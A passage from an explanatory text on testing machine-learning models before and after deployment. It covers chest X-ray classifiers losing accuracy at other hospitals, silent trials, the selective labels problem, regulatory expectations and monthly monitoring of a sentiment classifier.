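A model's pass rate does not estimate its accuracy on real posts, because the test's author chooses the items. A failure is still informative, since most people would get these sentences right. People who use the slang should check the items and replace them as the language changes.

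### Chest X-ray models at other hospitals

Rafferty and Rajan's results show why a hospital should test the exact model it plans to use. The table shows the AUC, averaged over six classes, of three networks that they trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford:

| Network | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | NIH (Maryland) | PadChest (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.828 | 0.563 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
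| ResNet101 | 0.816 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.880 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |

ResNet50 and ResNet101 have similar designs, were trained on the same images and scored about the same at Stanford. In Spain, ResNet50 was only slightly better than chance, while ResNet101 scored higher than it had at Stanford. Choosing by the best Stanford score would have meant using DenseNet161, which came second in Spain and last in Boston.

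Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once, so another run might rank them differently. Some classes were also rare. Only 48 of the 20,817 PadChest images they used showed a collapsed lung, and a tenth of the images went into the test set, so it would contain about five of those cases. The AUC for that class is therefore very imprecise. That imprecision can't explain the whole gap between the two ResNets, because going from chance to a perfect score on one class would raise a six-class average by only 0.08.

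A model trained on the Boston collection held up better in a test on X-rays from the US veterans' health system. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration Population*, compared its performance on 14 labels in the two collections and found little shift except for one label, an enlarged central part of the chest. The year of the X-ray made more difference than any other subgroup factor they examined, including age and sex.

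The AUCs also differed notably depending on which of two programs extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports. A hospital that uses such a program for its own test should have radiologists check a random sample of the labels.

Both studies tested research models. A commercial product may have different training data and thresholds, so neither result can replace a test of the product.

### Running the model silently

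A model that passes a test on stored data can still fail in daily use. The hospital's software might send it images in a different format, or include scans that the test left out. In a silent trial, the model processes each new case as it arrives, but staff don't see its answers and treat patients as usual. Evaluators later compare the answers with the diagnoses. They can also count the scans the software failed to process and the alarms staff would have received each day.

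Diagnoses are often missing for some patients because doctors order confirmatory tests only when they suspect a disease. Ulichney and Coston call this the selective labels problem. Suppose doctors test 80 of 100 patients with a cough and 20 of 100 without one. If a model is wrong about 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, its true error is 20%. Among the 100 tested patients, it makes 8 + 6 = 14 errors, so its measured error is only 14%.

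Dividing each group's errors by its chance of being tested corrects this: (8/0.8 + 6/0.2)/200 = 20%. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and, among patients with the same recorded features, testing doesn't depend on the disease. If doctors also decide whom to test using something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks, the estimate can still be wrong.

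A company can run a sentiment classifier silently in the same way, alongside the staff who already read the posts. The trial would show whether the weekly report would have led to different decisions. It can't show how staff would behave once they rely on the classifier, such as whether they would stop reading posts it labels positive.

### What regulators ask for

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles call for data that represent the intended patients and for tests under clinically relevant conditions.

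The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device performs as intended under normal conditions of use. Under the EU's AI Act, the data used to develop and test a high-risk system must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer and don't require a separate accuracy test at every hospital that buys the product.

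TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, recommends that researchers describe how the evaluation data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome. A hospital can use that description to judge how closely the study's patients resemble its own.

No comparable duty covers an ordinary tool that sorts posts about products by sentiment. This use is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, but not from plain text. The tool could count as high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate staff, since the list includes some uses in employment. The US has no general federal requirement to test sentiment tools before use.

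### How long a result lasts

A margin of error covers only the random variation from sampling one population. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if one hospital labelled enough scans to measure the model's accuracy there exactly, accuracy at the next hospital could easily be up to 14 points higher or lower. More labels from the first hospital would not narrow that range, but smaller tests at several hospitals would show how much accuracy varies.

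The result also becomes less reliable over time, as the variation by year in the veterans' X-rays suggests. A new scanner, a change in slang or an update to the model is a reason to test again. Between these changes, the company could label 100 random posts a month and investigate whenever the model gets fewer than 78 right. If accuracy stays at 85%, this rule raises a false alarm in about 2% of months. It detects a fall to 75% in about 70% of months, but a fall to 80% in only about a quarter of them. Pooling several months of labels would make the smaller fall easier to detect, but the warning would come later.
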